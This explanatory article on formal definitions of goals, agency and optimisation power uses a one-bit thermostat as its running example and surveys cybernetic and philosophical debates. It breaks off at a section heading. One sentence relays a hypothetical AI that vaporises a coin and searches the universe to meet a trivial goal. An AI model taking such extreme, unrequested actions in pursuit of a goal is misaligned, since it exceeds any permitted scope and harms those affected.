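# Formal definitions of intelligence for minimal agents with limited input and output channels

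## What is a minimal agent?

A minimal agent is a system with a few possible inputs, a few possible outputs and little or no memory, which may or may not count as having goals. The standard example is a household thermostat. Other examples are a bacterium that either swims straight or tumbles, if one ignores most of its chemistry, and a theoretical machine with two internal states. Cyberneticists, who from the 1940s studied control and feedback in animals and machines, used such systems to ask what purposeful behaviour consists of. Philosophers, theoretical biologists and researchers in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what an agent is) still use them this way.

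Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, uses a common description of agents as entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. Action and perception are fairly easy to define formally for a small system. Goal pursuit is harder, and Biehl's thesis defines entities, actions and perceptions but not goals. There are several formal definitions of goal pursuit, and there are also formal definitions of intelligence. Comparing them requires a common vocabulary and one example small enough to work through completely.

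### The loop of agent and environment

The usual model splits the world into an agent and an environment that exchange signals in discrete time steps. In each step, the agent emits one symbol from a finite set of outputs, or actions, and the environment then returns one symbol from a finite set of inputs, which different literatures call observations, percepts or sensor values. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) calls the two sets together the interface and requires at least two members in each. An agent needs a second possible output to vary its actions and a second possible input to learn anything from the environment.

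The agent's policy is the rule that gives its output for each history of inputs and outputs. A random policy gives a probability for each output instead. The environment is the same kind of rule, but it gives the agent's inputs in response to its outputs. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* points out that swapping the sets of inputs and outputs turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. A room that receives "on" or "off" and returns "cold" or "warm" therefore fits this definition of an agent as well as its thermostat does. Any difference between them has to come from something added to the loop, such as a goal.

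A policy describes what a system does but not how. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* separates the agent function, an abstract mapping from sequences of percepts to actions, from the agent program that implements it. For example, a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and a microprocessor with a digital thermometer can implement the same agent function.

The loop also presupposes a boundary between the agent and its environment. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that most systems allow several plausible boundaries, and that important quantities change with the choice. For example, the output is an electrical signal if the boundary encloses only the thermostat, but heat if it also includes the furnace. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that agents inside the world they act on are made of the same kind of parts as their surroundings and have no well-defined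 input and output channels. A real thermostat sits in the air it measures, and its own circuitry can warm the sensor. Treating a system this simple as having well-defined channels is still a mild idealisation.

In general, a policy can use the whole past to choose the next action. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013) calls a policy reactive if it uses only the latest observation. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the environment's state.) An agent with two possible inputs and two possible outputs has only four deterministic reactive policies, because each input can trigger either output. With full memory, a deterministic policy over three steps must specify an output for each of the 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible sequences of inputs, so there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, such policies.

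### The one-bit thermostat

The running example is a room with five possible temperatures, 1 to 5, and a heater that is either on or off. When the heater is on, the temperature rises by one each step, up to a maximum of 5. When it is off, the temperature falls by one each step, down to a minimum of 1. The sensor reads "cold" at temperatures 1 and 2 and "warm" at 3, 4 and 5, and the heater responds to the reading for the current temperature. The comfort band is 2 to 3.

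The four reactive policies are always on, always off, heat when cold, and heat when warm. Each row below traces one policy from every starting temperature. The dots mean that the last temperature or alternation repeats forever.

| Policy | Start at 1 | Start at 2 | Start at 3 | Start at 4 | Start at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5… | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5… | 3, 4, 5, 5… | 4, 5, 5… | 5, 5… |
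| Always off | 1, 1… | 2, 1, 1… | 3, 2, 1, 1… | 4, 3, 2, 1, 1… | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1… |
| Heat when cold | 1, 2, 3, 2, 3… | 2, 3, 2, 3… | 3, 2, 3, 2… | 4, 3, 2, 3… | 5, 4, 3, 2, 3… |
| Heat when warm | 1, 1… | 2, 1, 1… | 3, 4, 5, 5… | 4, 5, 5… | 5, 5… |

Only "heat when cold" brings the room into the comfort band from every starting temperature and keeps it there. The room reaches the band within two steps and then alternates between 2 and 3. "Always on" settles at 5 and "always off" at 1, though both pass through the band from some starting temperatures. "Heat when warm" drives the room to 5 if the sensor first reads warm and to 1 if it first reads cold.

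This can also be proved without the table. The heater must be on at temperature 2, or the room drops to 1. It must be off at temperature 3, or the room climbs to 4. Since 2 reads cold and 3 reads warm, a reactive policy that stays in the band must heat when the reading is cold and switch off when it is warm, and exactly one policy does this.

The comfort band is an example of a "good set", the term Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* for the states of agent and environment that an observer counts as success. The rules for the heater and the sensor don't include the band, so deleting it from the description would leave every temperature in the table the same.

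Many definitions of intelligence use reward instead, a number that indicates how well things are going. In the agent model of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the input has two parts, an ordinary observation and a reward. The one-bit thermostat receives no reward, but an observer can still score it from outside, giving 1 for each step in the band and 0 for each step elsewhere. If the room sent this score along with the reading, the thermostat would receive "cold, 0" at temperature 1, "cold, 1" at 2, "warm, 1" at 3, and "warm, 0" at 4 and 5. It would then have four possible inputs instead of two, and sixteen reactive policies instead of four. Because this would make it a different and better-informed agent, only the observer has the score in the running example.

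### Moore machines

A Moore machine is a finite machine whose output depends on its internal state and whose next state depends on its current state and input. Virgo and colleagues write it as a set of states X, a readout function r that turns the state into an action, and an update function u that turns the state and the latest sensor value into the next state. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) uses a version with random state changes, and also treats inputs as sensor values and outputs as actions.

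"Heat when cold" needs two states, C and W, one for each reading. The readout is on in state C and off in state W, and the update moves the machine to the state that matches the new reading. The same construction works for any reactive policy. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (2013) describes policies as graphs in which each node has an action and each observation determines the next node. In this representation, a reactive policy is a graph with one node per observation. The internal states of such a machine store only the last input.

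Real thermostats often have a little more memory. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) considered one that turns the heat on a degree below the set temperature, turns it off a degree above, and leaves it unchanged in between. In that range, its output depends on which limit the room's temperature last crossed. No reactive policy can do this, but a Moore machine with two states, heating and not heating, can.

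Some tasks are impossible without memory. If the comfort band in the running example moves up to 3 to 4 and nothing else changes, both temperatures in the band read "warm". A reactive policy must then do the same thing at both, so it either overshoots to 5 or sinks to 2. A machine with four states can do the task. It keeps the heater off until the reading is cold, heats until the reading is warm, heats for one more step, and then alternates off and on. The temperature settles into alternating between 3 and 4. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* states more generally that the optimal policy is usually not reactive when the agent sees only part of the state.

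We must specify the order of events to couple a Moore machine to an environment. Virgo and colleagues have the agent act first, then the environment changes and produces a sensor value, and then the agent updates its state. The room is a Mealy machine, which takes in an action and returns both a new temperature and a reading in the same step. The agent and room together form a system with 2 × 5 = 10 joint states, each with exactly one successor.

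Virgo and colleagues make "stays in the band" precise by calling an agent a good regulator if there is a regulating set. This is a non-empty set of joint states, all inside the good set, that the system never leaves once it enters. For "heat when cold", the regulating set has two joint states, C with temperature 2 and W with temperature 3, and each leads to the other. The remaining three policies have no regulating set for this band.

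Timing can undo that. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers make the environment a Moore machine too, and both machines change state at the same moment. A thermostat in that framework therefore acts on a reading that is one step old, a delay the one-bit thermostat does not have. If it follows the same rule of heating when cold, the room's temperature cycles through 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 from every starting state and is outside the band for two of every six steps.

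### Bits, entropy, mutual information and description length

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The channel width of an input or output is the number of bits that can pass through it in one time step. A channel with two possible symbols is one bit wide, and a channel with four is two bits wide. The thermostat's input and output each have two possible symbols, so each is one bit wide.

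Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, define it as the sum, over all outcomes, of p × log₂(1/p), where p is the outcome's probability. For N equally likely outcomes, this equals log₂ N, so five equally likely temperatures have an entropy of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. At those temperatures, the sensor reads cold with probability 2/5 and warm with probability 3/5, so its reading has an entropy of about 0.97 bits. This is slightly below the channel's maximum of 1 bit because the two readings are not equally likely.

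The mutual information between two variables is the drop in uncertainty about one that comes from learning the other. The reading removes 0.97 of the 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the temperature, leaving 1.35. The mutual information between the reading and the heater is zero under "always on", because the heater does the same thing whatever the reading. It is 0.97 bits under both "heat when cold" and "heat when warm", because it measures how much the output depends on the input, not whether that dependence does any good.

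The description length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it and then halts. If a settled thermostat alternates between on and off for a thousand steps, the log has a short description, because a program can print it by repeating one pair five hundred times. A log of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than a thousand bits.

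Entropy is a property of a source of possible messages, while description length is a property of a single object, and the two can differ greatly. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a source with only two messages. Its entropy is at most one bit, but each message could be a long string with no pattern, so its description length could be arbitrarily large. Description length also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the description length by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for long objects. But picking out one of the thermostat's four policies takes only two bits, and the change can be much larger than that.

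### What is in dispute

People who agree on every trace in the table still disagree about whether such a system has a goal, how to measure its success, and whether survival or other limits belong in the definition.

McCarthy held that a thermostat can have three beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He called this ascription legitimate, though he admitted that he said so partly to provoke. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, allows a similar ascription. Others require more of an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) accepts that the thermostat is the standard example of what artificial intelligence calls "simple reflex agents", but uses "agency" in its own sense only for systems that deliberate. *When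 Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places the thermostat below the minimum for an agent, because a thermostat compares the temperature with a setpoint but never weighs what the difference means in its situation.

Part of this disagreement is about whether behaviour is enough evidence of agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) uses the thermostat to argue that it is not, because systems that behave alike may work differently inside. Many formal definitions still start from behaviour. For instance, in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) take a process with inputs and outputs and ask how its behaviour might relate to pursuing a goal.

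Success is hard to measure even when the goal is agreed. Starting from temperature 1, "always on" and "heat when cold" produce the same temperatures for two steps, so a score based only on those steps is the same for both. The score also depends on the choice of good set. If success meant temperature 5, "always on" would be the only policy to succeed from every start. Another approach is to calculate how unlikely so good a result would be under some baseline, such as a heater that switches at random. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal measure of intelligence adds up expected reward over all computable environments, rather than a single room, and gives simpler ones more weight.

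The dispute over survival starts from a difference between thermostats and animals. A thermostat lasts as long in a room stuck at 5 as in a comfortable one, but an animal dies if its body temperature drifts too far. *A Matter of Time* (2026) observes that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, but the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. Whether a definition should reflect that difference is an open question. Virgo and colleagues' good set can be defined over a room's temperature or an organism's own, using the same mathematics. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest scoring actions by the probability that the agent survives indefinitely, as a complement to ordinary goals.

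Limits on time, memory and energy raise a similar problem. Zimmermann and colleagues' machines must produce an output every cycle, so an agent that needs ten cycles to work out its next move has to emit provisional outputs in the meantime. A definition based only on the policy, without timing, does not penalize slow thinking.

Small cases help with all of this because one can list everything they do. Four policies and five starting temperatures make twenty traces, few enough to check by hand how a definition applies to each. If a measure of success at keeping the room between 2 and 3 ranks "heat when warm" above "heat when cold", the measure is wrong. There are 64 possible Moore machines with two states, two inputs and two outputs, which is tedious but feasible to check by hand, whereas with four states there are more than a million. In a room with five temperatures, each two-state machine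 must start repeating itself within ten steps.

Beyond that, people sample machines at random. Zimmermann and colleagues drew 100,000 random Moore machines for each number of states from two to eight, and ran them for 100 steps in each of 500 fixed environments. They recorded how far each machine fell short of the best one in each environment, and looked for the machine whose worst shortfall was smallest. That shortfall shrank as they added states, but each additional state reduced it by less. They call the result preliminary, but the number of states gave them a simple measure of an agent's complexity that they could vary.

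McCarthy started with thermostats because their simplicity makes it clearer what ascribing a belief involves. But in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983), he conceded that nobody would bother with the concept of belief if thermostats were all there was to think about, just as nobody would need the concept of number for zero and one alone.

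## Can a thermostat have a goal?

### Purpose as negative feedback

The modern dispute over purpose in machines began with self-steering weapons during the Second World War. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour only by an object's outputs and how they relate to its inputs, ignoring what is inside. Under its definition, behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as aiming at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock, although its maker had a purpose for it, doesn't because its movement has no particular final condition.

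In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal. They admitted that this was vague, and used feedback to make it more precise. Feedback is negative when signals from the goal restrict outputs that would otherwise overshoot it, and positive when it adds to the input signal instead of correcting it. They reserved "teleological", an old word for anything that aims at an end, for behaviour controlled by its own error, the gap between the object's present state and the final one. They thought teleology had a bad name because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. The error exists in the present, so this definition doesn't require that.

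The idea predates cybernetics. In 1917, Perry discussed a very similar thesis in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, with thermostats and steam-engine governors among the examples. He provisionally proposed a stricter definition, under which an action has a purpose when it happens because it agrees with the agent's expectation.

In the one-bit thermostat, the sign of the feedback distinguishes two policies that mutual information does not. Under "heat when cold", a rise in temperature eventually turns the heater off. Under "heat when warm", a rise turns the heater on, and the room's temperature moves to an extreme. The policies "always on" and "always off" have no feedback.

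In the 1943 scheme, the answer also depends on where one draws the thermostat's boundary. Purposeful behaviour must be active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy of its output. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed an object that only controls outside energy, such as a soaring bird, as passive. A thermostat can therefore have a purpose if it includes the furnace and fuel, but not if it is only the switch on the wall.

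### Taylor and Jonas

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked nearly all of this in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that defining behaviour as any change of an object relative to its surroundings makes a motionless object "behave" whenever things move around it. The account also left "correlation" undefined. More seriously, it seemed to count too many things as purposeful, such as a pendulum that swings back to its lowest point after a gust of wind, an example that Tugby traces to Taylor in *Teleology*. It also seemed to leave out searches for things that don't exist, such as the philosophers' stone, since a nonexistent object sends no signals.

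The missing-object problem is a stronger objection to the phrase "signals from the goal" than to the theory. A torpedo's target makes a noise, but a thermostat's comfort band emits nothing, and the thermostat responds only to the room's current temperature. The wording about error covers both cases, because there can be an error even if the goal doesn't exist anywhere.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener said that Taylor objected to almost everything in the original paper. They mostly accepted that their definition of purpose was broad. According to Tugby, they were content to count a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed. To find an object's goal, they proposed changing its situation and seeing whether it changes its behaviour to reach the same end.

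Taylor suspected that anyone who names a machine's goal is borrowing a human one without acknowledging it. He proposed that purposive behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. But he allowed both to be tacit, as when someone sits on a chair without thinking about whether it will hold, which makes the requirement much easier to meet. McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats, so the dispute over whether a thermostat has a goal can also arise over whether it has beliefs.

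Hans Jonas, a philosopher of biology, made a different objection in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953). In Sachs's (2022) reconstruction in *Naturalized Teleology*, Jonas starts with a human pilot steering a torpedo. The purpose belongs to the pilot. If engineers replace the pilot with a regulator, neither the regulator nor the torpedo as a whole acquires the purpose, and the torpedo remains an instrument for somebody else's ends. Animals act because they need things, and Jonas thought feedback was at best necessary for that kind of purpose, not sufficient. By this standard, the thermostat has no purpose because a cold room doesn't harm it.

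Defenders of the behavioural approach reply that the designer's intentions don't determine what a machine aims at. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a weapon organised so that it kills innocent people, against its designer's wishes. Similarly, a thermostat that came together by accident would regulate a room's temperature just as well as a designed one. These cases show that a machine's behaviour can have a direction its designer never intended, but they don't answer Jonas's point about whether the machine cares about the result.

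Sachs agrees with Jonas that the feedback in a torpedo leaves out need, but rejects his claim that science cannot explain need, since theoretical biologists now describe how an organism's processes sustain one another. Jonas had believed that only a living observer, drawing on its own experience of life, could recognise purpose in other living things.

### Plasticity and persistence

From the 1940s to the 1960s, E. S. Russell, Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite, Ernest Nagel and others tried to specify which patterns of behaviour make a system goal-directed. Nagel considered two other approaches. One modelled all goals on human intentions, which fits protozoa and plants badly. The other looked for an internal program, but *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays* points out, in agreement with Nagel, that people recognise goal-directed behaviour without being able to inspect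 any program.

The resulting theory has two main criteria, which Tugby states in terms of a specific outcome. A system is plastic if it achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course. A disturbance is something that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate.

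Three of the four reactive policies are plastic with respect to some outcome:

| Policy | Feedback | Where it settles from all five starts | Changes its output to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | None | 5 | No |
| Always off | None | 1 | No |
| Heat when cold | Negative | Alternates between 2 and 3 | Yes |
| Heat when warm | Positive | No common end | No |

Plasticity is so easy to satisfy that even an "always on" heater does, as Taylor's pendulum does. If something pushes the room down to 2, it returns to 5 without any change in what the heater does. Persistence rules this heater out, because a push counts as a disturbance only if the heater must compensate for it.

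Comparing "heat when cold" with a timer shows that the thermostat's rule compensates for disturbances. The timer switches the heater on and off at alternate steps, whatever the reading. If it starts at the right moment, it also keeps the room alternating between 2 and 3. If sunshine then warms the room from 3 to 5 just as the heater is due to go off, the timer continues its pattern and the room alternates between 4 and 5 from then on. The thermostat instead keeps the heater off until the room cools to 2, then resumes its cycle.

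The thermostat has very little persistence beyond that. If a window stays open and lowers the temperature by an extra degree at every step, the room holds steady with the heater on and falls by two degrees with it off. A room that starts at 2 or 4 settles at 2, inside the band. One that starts at 1, 3 or 5 settles at 1 with the heater running. The thermostat has no second heater and can't shut the window. Russell wanted "the use of alternative means towards the same end", and one switch offers hardly any alternatives. If the sensor jams at "cold", the policy becomes "always on".

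Nagel's formal version allows for this because it treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. In Tugby's account of it, each part of a system that affects whether the system is in its goal state G is given a variable. A primary variation is a change in one variable that would take the system out of G if the others stayed the same. The system is directively organised if the other parts then change to keep it in G or bring it back. The more such variations it can handle, the more directively organised it is. The thermostat and room can handle a one-off jump to any of the five temperatures, but not a permanent draught.

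A ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl seems to satisfy this too. Nagel excluded it by adding a condition from Sommerhoff that the variables must be independent. If a steam engine is disconnected from its governor, any engine speed can occur with any position of the governor's arms. A thermostat also meets the condition, because if the wire between the sensor and the heater is cut, any temperature can occur with either heater setting. The ball does not meet it, because the force on the ball follows from its position by the laws of motion, and there is nothing to disconnect. Tugby wonders whether the extra condition is needed, since the ball could be called goal-directed to a much lower degree.

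Failure is a harder problem for theories that infer a system's goal from its successful outcomes. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that overshoots a moving light, corrects too hard, and swings ever more widely until it misses altogether. They compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they lift a glass. The patient plainly has a goal, but these theories can't identify it without a successful outcome. Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching by an empty mousehole, where nothing the cat does shows that it is waiting for a mouse rather than a bird.

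One repair is to ask what the system would do in other circumstances. With the heater unplugged, the rule "heat when cold" would still bring the room into the band if someone plugged the heater back in. Tugby argues that such conditionals have counterexamples. Suppose a cat is after a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat has the goal of catching a mouse, yet it would not catch one that appeared. Adding "unless something interferes" makes the conditional trivially true if the phrase means only "unless something stops the outcome". He suggests that goal-directedness might instead be a real power of the system, and that the conditionals hold because of this power.

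Even if a thermostat never fails, its behaviour doesn't determine what its goal is. The rule "heat when cold" keeps the room between 2 and 3, but it also guarantees that the heater never runs for more than two steps in a row. Someone who saw only this behaviour could equally well say that the thermostat's goal is to rest the heater. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* reports that Nagel regarded it as an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis.

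### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett asked when it is useful to treat a system as having goals, and described three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, one uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. In a thermostat, for example, the metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit. From the design stance, one assumes that the system works as designed, so a "cold" reading will turn the heater on. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the system acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. One then predicts that the thermostat will turn the heater on because it wants to keep the room within the temperature band and believes the room is cold.

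The intentional stance is of little use for the one-bit thermostat. A complete design-stance description of the device takes only two bits, while a description in terms of beliefs and a comfort band is longer and predicts nothing extra. In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett granted that one could describe even a lectern as wanting to stay where it is, but this tells us nothing we couldn't already predict. He still counted the thermostat as a believer, at the lowest edge of the class, because he saw no sharp line between it and more complicated systems. Later formal work uses statistics to compare agent and device explanations of the same behaviour.

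Dennett thought there was no particular moment, as a thermostat is made more complex, at which real representation begins. A simple thermostat's states are about very little. Connected to other equipment, the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its rule, "heat when cold", only swaps two symbols, as an inverter in a computer chip does, and nothing in the rule refers to temperature. As the device gains more ways of sensing and warming the room, there are fewer other jobs it could do, and it becomes more natural to say that its states are about this room.

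McCarthy's 1979 paper gives a similar test. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. The one-bit thermostat has only two states, so it has none left to represent McCarthy's third belief, that the room is OK. The thermostat is in the same state when the room is at a comfortable 3 as when it is at 5. If its goal is for the room to be OK, it can never believe that it has succeeded.

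McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, which leaves open what it means to have a goal. For Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, whether a system has a goal depends on both the system and its observer. As Matuschak summarizes this view in *Rich Sutton*, a system is goal-seeking if it is more usefully understood through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. The resident of a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the place warm, while a technician repairing it does better to think about the wiring.

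Treating goals as relative to the observer fits how people talk, but it makes intelligence harder to measure. If the resident and the technician disagree about whether the thermostat has a goal, they will also disagree about whether there is anything to measure. Dennett's version depends less on the observer, who chooses whether to adopt the intentional stance but can't choose whether its predictions come true. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) leave open whether thermostats are true agents. They argue that a theory should still explain in what sense a thermostat behaves like one, even if the sceptics are right that it lacks something important.

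### Dretske's demand

Fred Dretske, one of the sceptics, required in "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999) that an agent's internal states cause its behaviour because of what they mean. It isn't enough for a state to have a meaning and also cause something. In an earlier book he gave the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would break even if they had none.

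The bend of a thermostat's metal strip carries information about the temperature and also closes the switch, but it closes the switch because an engineer put the contact there. If the strip were wired the other way, the thermostat would turn the heat on when the room was warm, even though the strip would still indicate the same thing. In Dretske's view, learning is different. When an animal learns, an internal state comes to control its movements because of what that state indicates.

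One could build a thermostat that arguably meets this condition. It would try each of the four policies, receive a score for every step in the comfort band, and keep the policy with the highest total. Its "cold" state would then control the heater because of what it indicates. This machine differs from the one-bit thermostat, but once it has settled on "heat when cold" and stopped learning, it behaves exactly like one built with that policy.

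Dennett objected to giving so much weight to the wiring's origin. Natural selection shaped our nervous systems much as engineers shape machines, so if a state can't have a meaning of its own when an outside process gave it its job, many of our states can't either. Dretske could answer that learning, unlike selection, happens within the individual's life. But he would then have to accept that two machines with identical parts and behaviour could differ in whether they are agents.

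### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control*, an essay on an online forum for AI alignment research, makes a related distinction, arguing that people use "optimiser" for two different things. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs a single choice. The essay's main example is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that repeatedly tries candidate solutions. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world, so every step counts because it can't go back and try another.

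Tracing all four policies from all five starts and picking "heat when cold" is selection, while running that policy in a room is control. The thermostat doesn't compare anything, and it doesn't store the band it maintains. *Selection vs Control* observes that actual thermostats do store a target temperature, though one can imagine similar devices that don't. In the one-bit thermostat, the closest thing to a target is the temperature at which the sensor switches from cold to warm. Raising it by one degree will make the room alternate between 3 and 4 instead.

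The essay was a response to a definition that requires an optimiser to search internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. This excludes thermostats and, according to the essay, probably guided missiles and plants. A chess program qualifies because it finds its moves by search, even though it is also a controller, since it has one game to play and cannot take moves back. The essay suggests that systems become agent-like before they reach the level of a chess program, and that a measure of "control power" might rank a thermostat well above a bottle cap, which does its job without a sensor.

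It offers no formal definition, and every definition it tries has awkward cases. Natural selection, for example, is clearly selection, but it is never run as a rehearsal in which only the final result matters. The distinction between selection and control still matters for measurement. With a selection process, one can compare the chosen option with others picked at random from the same explicit list. A controller produces only one trajectory, so one has to decide what would have happened without the controller.

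### Three claims about the thermostat

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that the thermostat behaves as if it had a goal, that it represents a goal, and that the goal is its own.

A thermostat's behaviour is enough to test whether it acts as if it had a goal. A thermostat that follows the rule "heat when cold" barely passes, because it can compensate for a sudden change in temperature but little else. Acting this way is all that Rosenblueth and colleagues required for having a goal, and most of what Dennett and Sutton required.

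One has to look inside a thermostat to find out whether it represents a goal. A household thermostat with a dial has a part that stands for the desired temperature, and turning the dial changes what the device does. The one-bit thermostat has only a switching point in its sensor, and its two states record the reading rather than the target. Dretske would also ask how a part that stands for the target came to control the heater.

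Whether a thermostat's goal is its own depends on its history or on whether it needs anything. According to Jonas, the goal belongs to whoever wants the room warm, and making the thermostat more sensitive or flexible would not change that.

A system can meet one of these conditions without the others. A chess program represents what counts as winning, but on Jonas's view that purpose still belongs to its programmers. A bacterium that swims towards sugar may have no internal description of sugar as a target, but the bacterium itself starves if it swims the wrong way.

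## How much optimisation does a simple agent do?

Suppose everyone agrees that the one-bit thermostat's job is to keep the room between 2 and 3. The policy "heat when cold" does the job, but how much of an achievement this is depends on how easily the room could have ended up there anyway. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on it. One ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, counts those at least as good as the actual one, and calculates:

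optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

On Yudkowsky's measure, the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two in eight, or one in four, are at least that good. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. Yudkowsky used a logarithm because these shares are often tiny. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

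If some outcomes are more likely than others, the share becomes the probability of doing at least this well under a baseline, which is a model of what happens when nothing is optimising. The score then measures how much the result would surprise someone who believed there was no optimiser.

### One thermostat, five scores

There are two obvious things to count in the running example. Only one of the four reactive policies keeps the room in the band from every starting temperature, so "heat when cold" scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The other three score 0, because all four policies do at least as well as they do. One can also count temperatures. Two of the five are in the band, so if all five are equally likely, the thermostat scores log₂(5/2), or about 1.32 bits. Other baselines give other scores for the same device:

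| Baseline for "heat when cold" | Chance of doing as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Five equally likely temperatures | 2/5 | 1.32 |
| The four reactive policies | 1/4 | 2 |
| The 64 two-state Moore machines | 2/64 | 5 |
| Random switching for ten steps, starting in the band | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| Heater unplugged, after the room has cooled | 0 | Infinite |

Only two of the 64 Moore machines can do the task from every start, and they are the same thermostat with its state names swapped. The thermostat scores 5 bits instead of 2 only because this comparison includes more alternatives that fail.

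The thermostat's score against random switching depends on how long it runs. When the room is at 2 or 3, exactly one heater setting keeps it in the band, so random switching has an even chance of taking the room out of the band at each step. The thermostat's score therefore rises by one bit per step. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader noticed the same effect with a machine that solves a puzzle like a Rubik's cube. Running the machine twice doubles its score, although it is no stronger. The reader suggested dividing the score by the number of runs. For the thermostat, dividing by the number of steps gives one bit per step, which is the width of its output channel.

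The score also depends on the number of possible outcomes. In a room with a hundred possible temperatures instead of five, the same thermostat would still bring the room to 2 and 3, but would score log₂(100/2), or 5.64 bits. When there are few possible outcomes, the score stays low. Another comment describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. It can't score more than about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then searches the universe to make sure the coin is gone.

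An easy task can still give a high score. One commenter compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same, which leaves only two acceptable answers and gives a score of 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Far more answers are acceptable, so the score is lower, but a few lines of code can do only the first task. Yudkowsky replied that people find the first task easy because they see the short program at once. He considered how impressive a solution looks to people a more complicated idea, which would have to be built from optimisation power. He also distinguished optimisation power in a single domain from intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "efficient" takes into account the resources an agent uses.

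### Choosing the baseline

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the baseline an explicit part of the definition, as a "default distribution" that gives the probability of each outcome if the agent doesn't act or takes some default action. One reader objected in the comments that, under a measure like this, an agent seems to optimise less the more one knows about how it works. Someone who has read the thermostat's wiring diagram is certain that the room will end up in the band, so they would credit the thermostat with −log₂ 1 = 0 bits of optimisation. By the same logic, a programmer who knew where their own optimisation algorithm would end up would have to say that it optimised nothing.

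The defender replied that the surprise is relative to a prior belief that no optimiser is present. Reading the wiring diagram makes the result less surprising to the reader, but it doesn't change how surprising the result would have been without a thermostat. The defender also compared optimisation power to length, which measures how much of an object there is but doesn't define what an object is. This didn't satisfy the critics, one of whom said that working out the correct default distribution was "the entire problem", since that distribution already determines how hard the goal is to reach.

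The reply does deal with the wiring diagram, because an observer needs no knowledge of the thermostat to run the room without it and see what happens. But "without the thermostat" could mean that the heater is unplugged or that it switches at random. The formula gives infinity in the first case and 1.32 bits in the second, and nothing in it determines which case to use.

Using the score to detect an optimiser raises a separate difficulty. Yudkowsky noted that highly optimised results are strong evidence of an optimisation process. A commenter replied that the strength of this evidence also depends on what optimisers usually achieve. If every optimiser under consideration would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even if the result is unlikely to occur by chance.

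### Partial success

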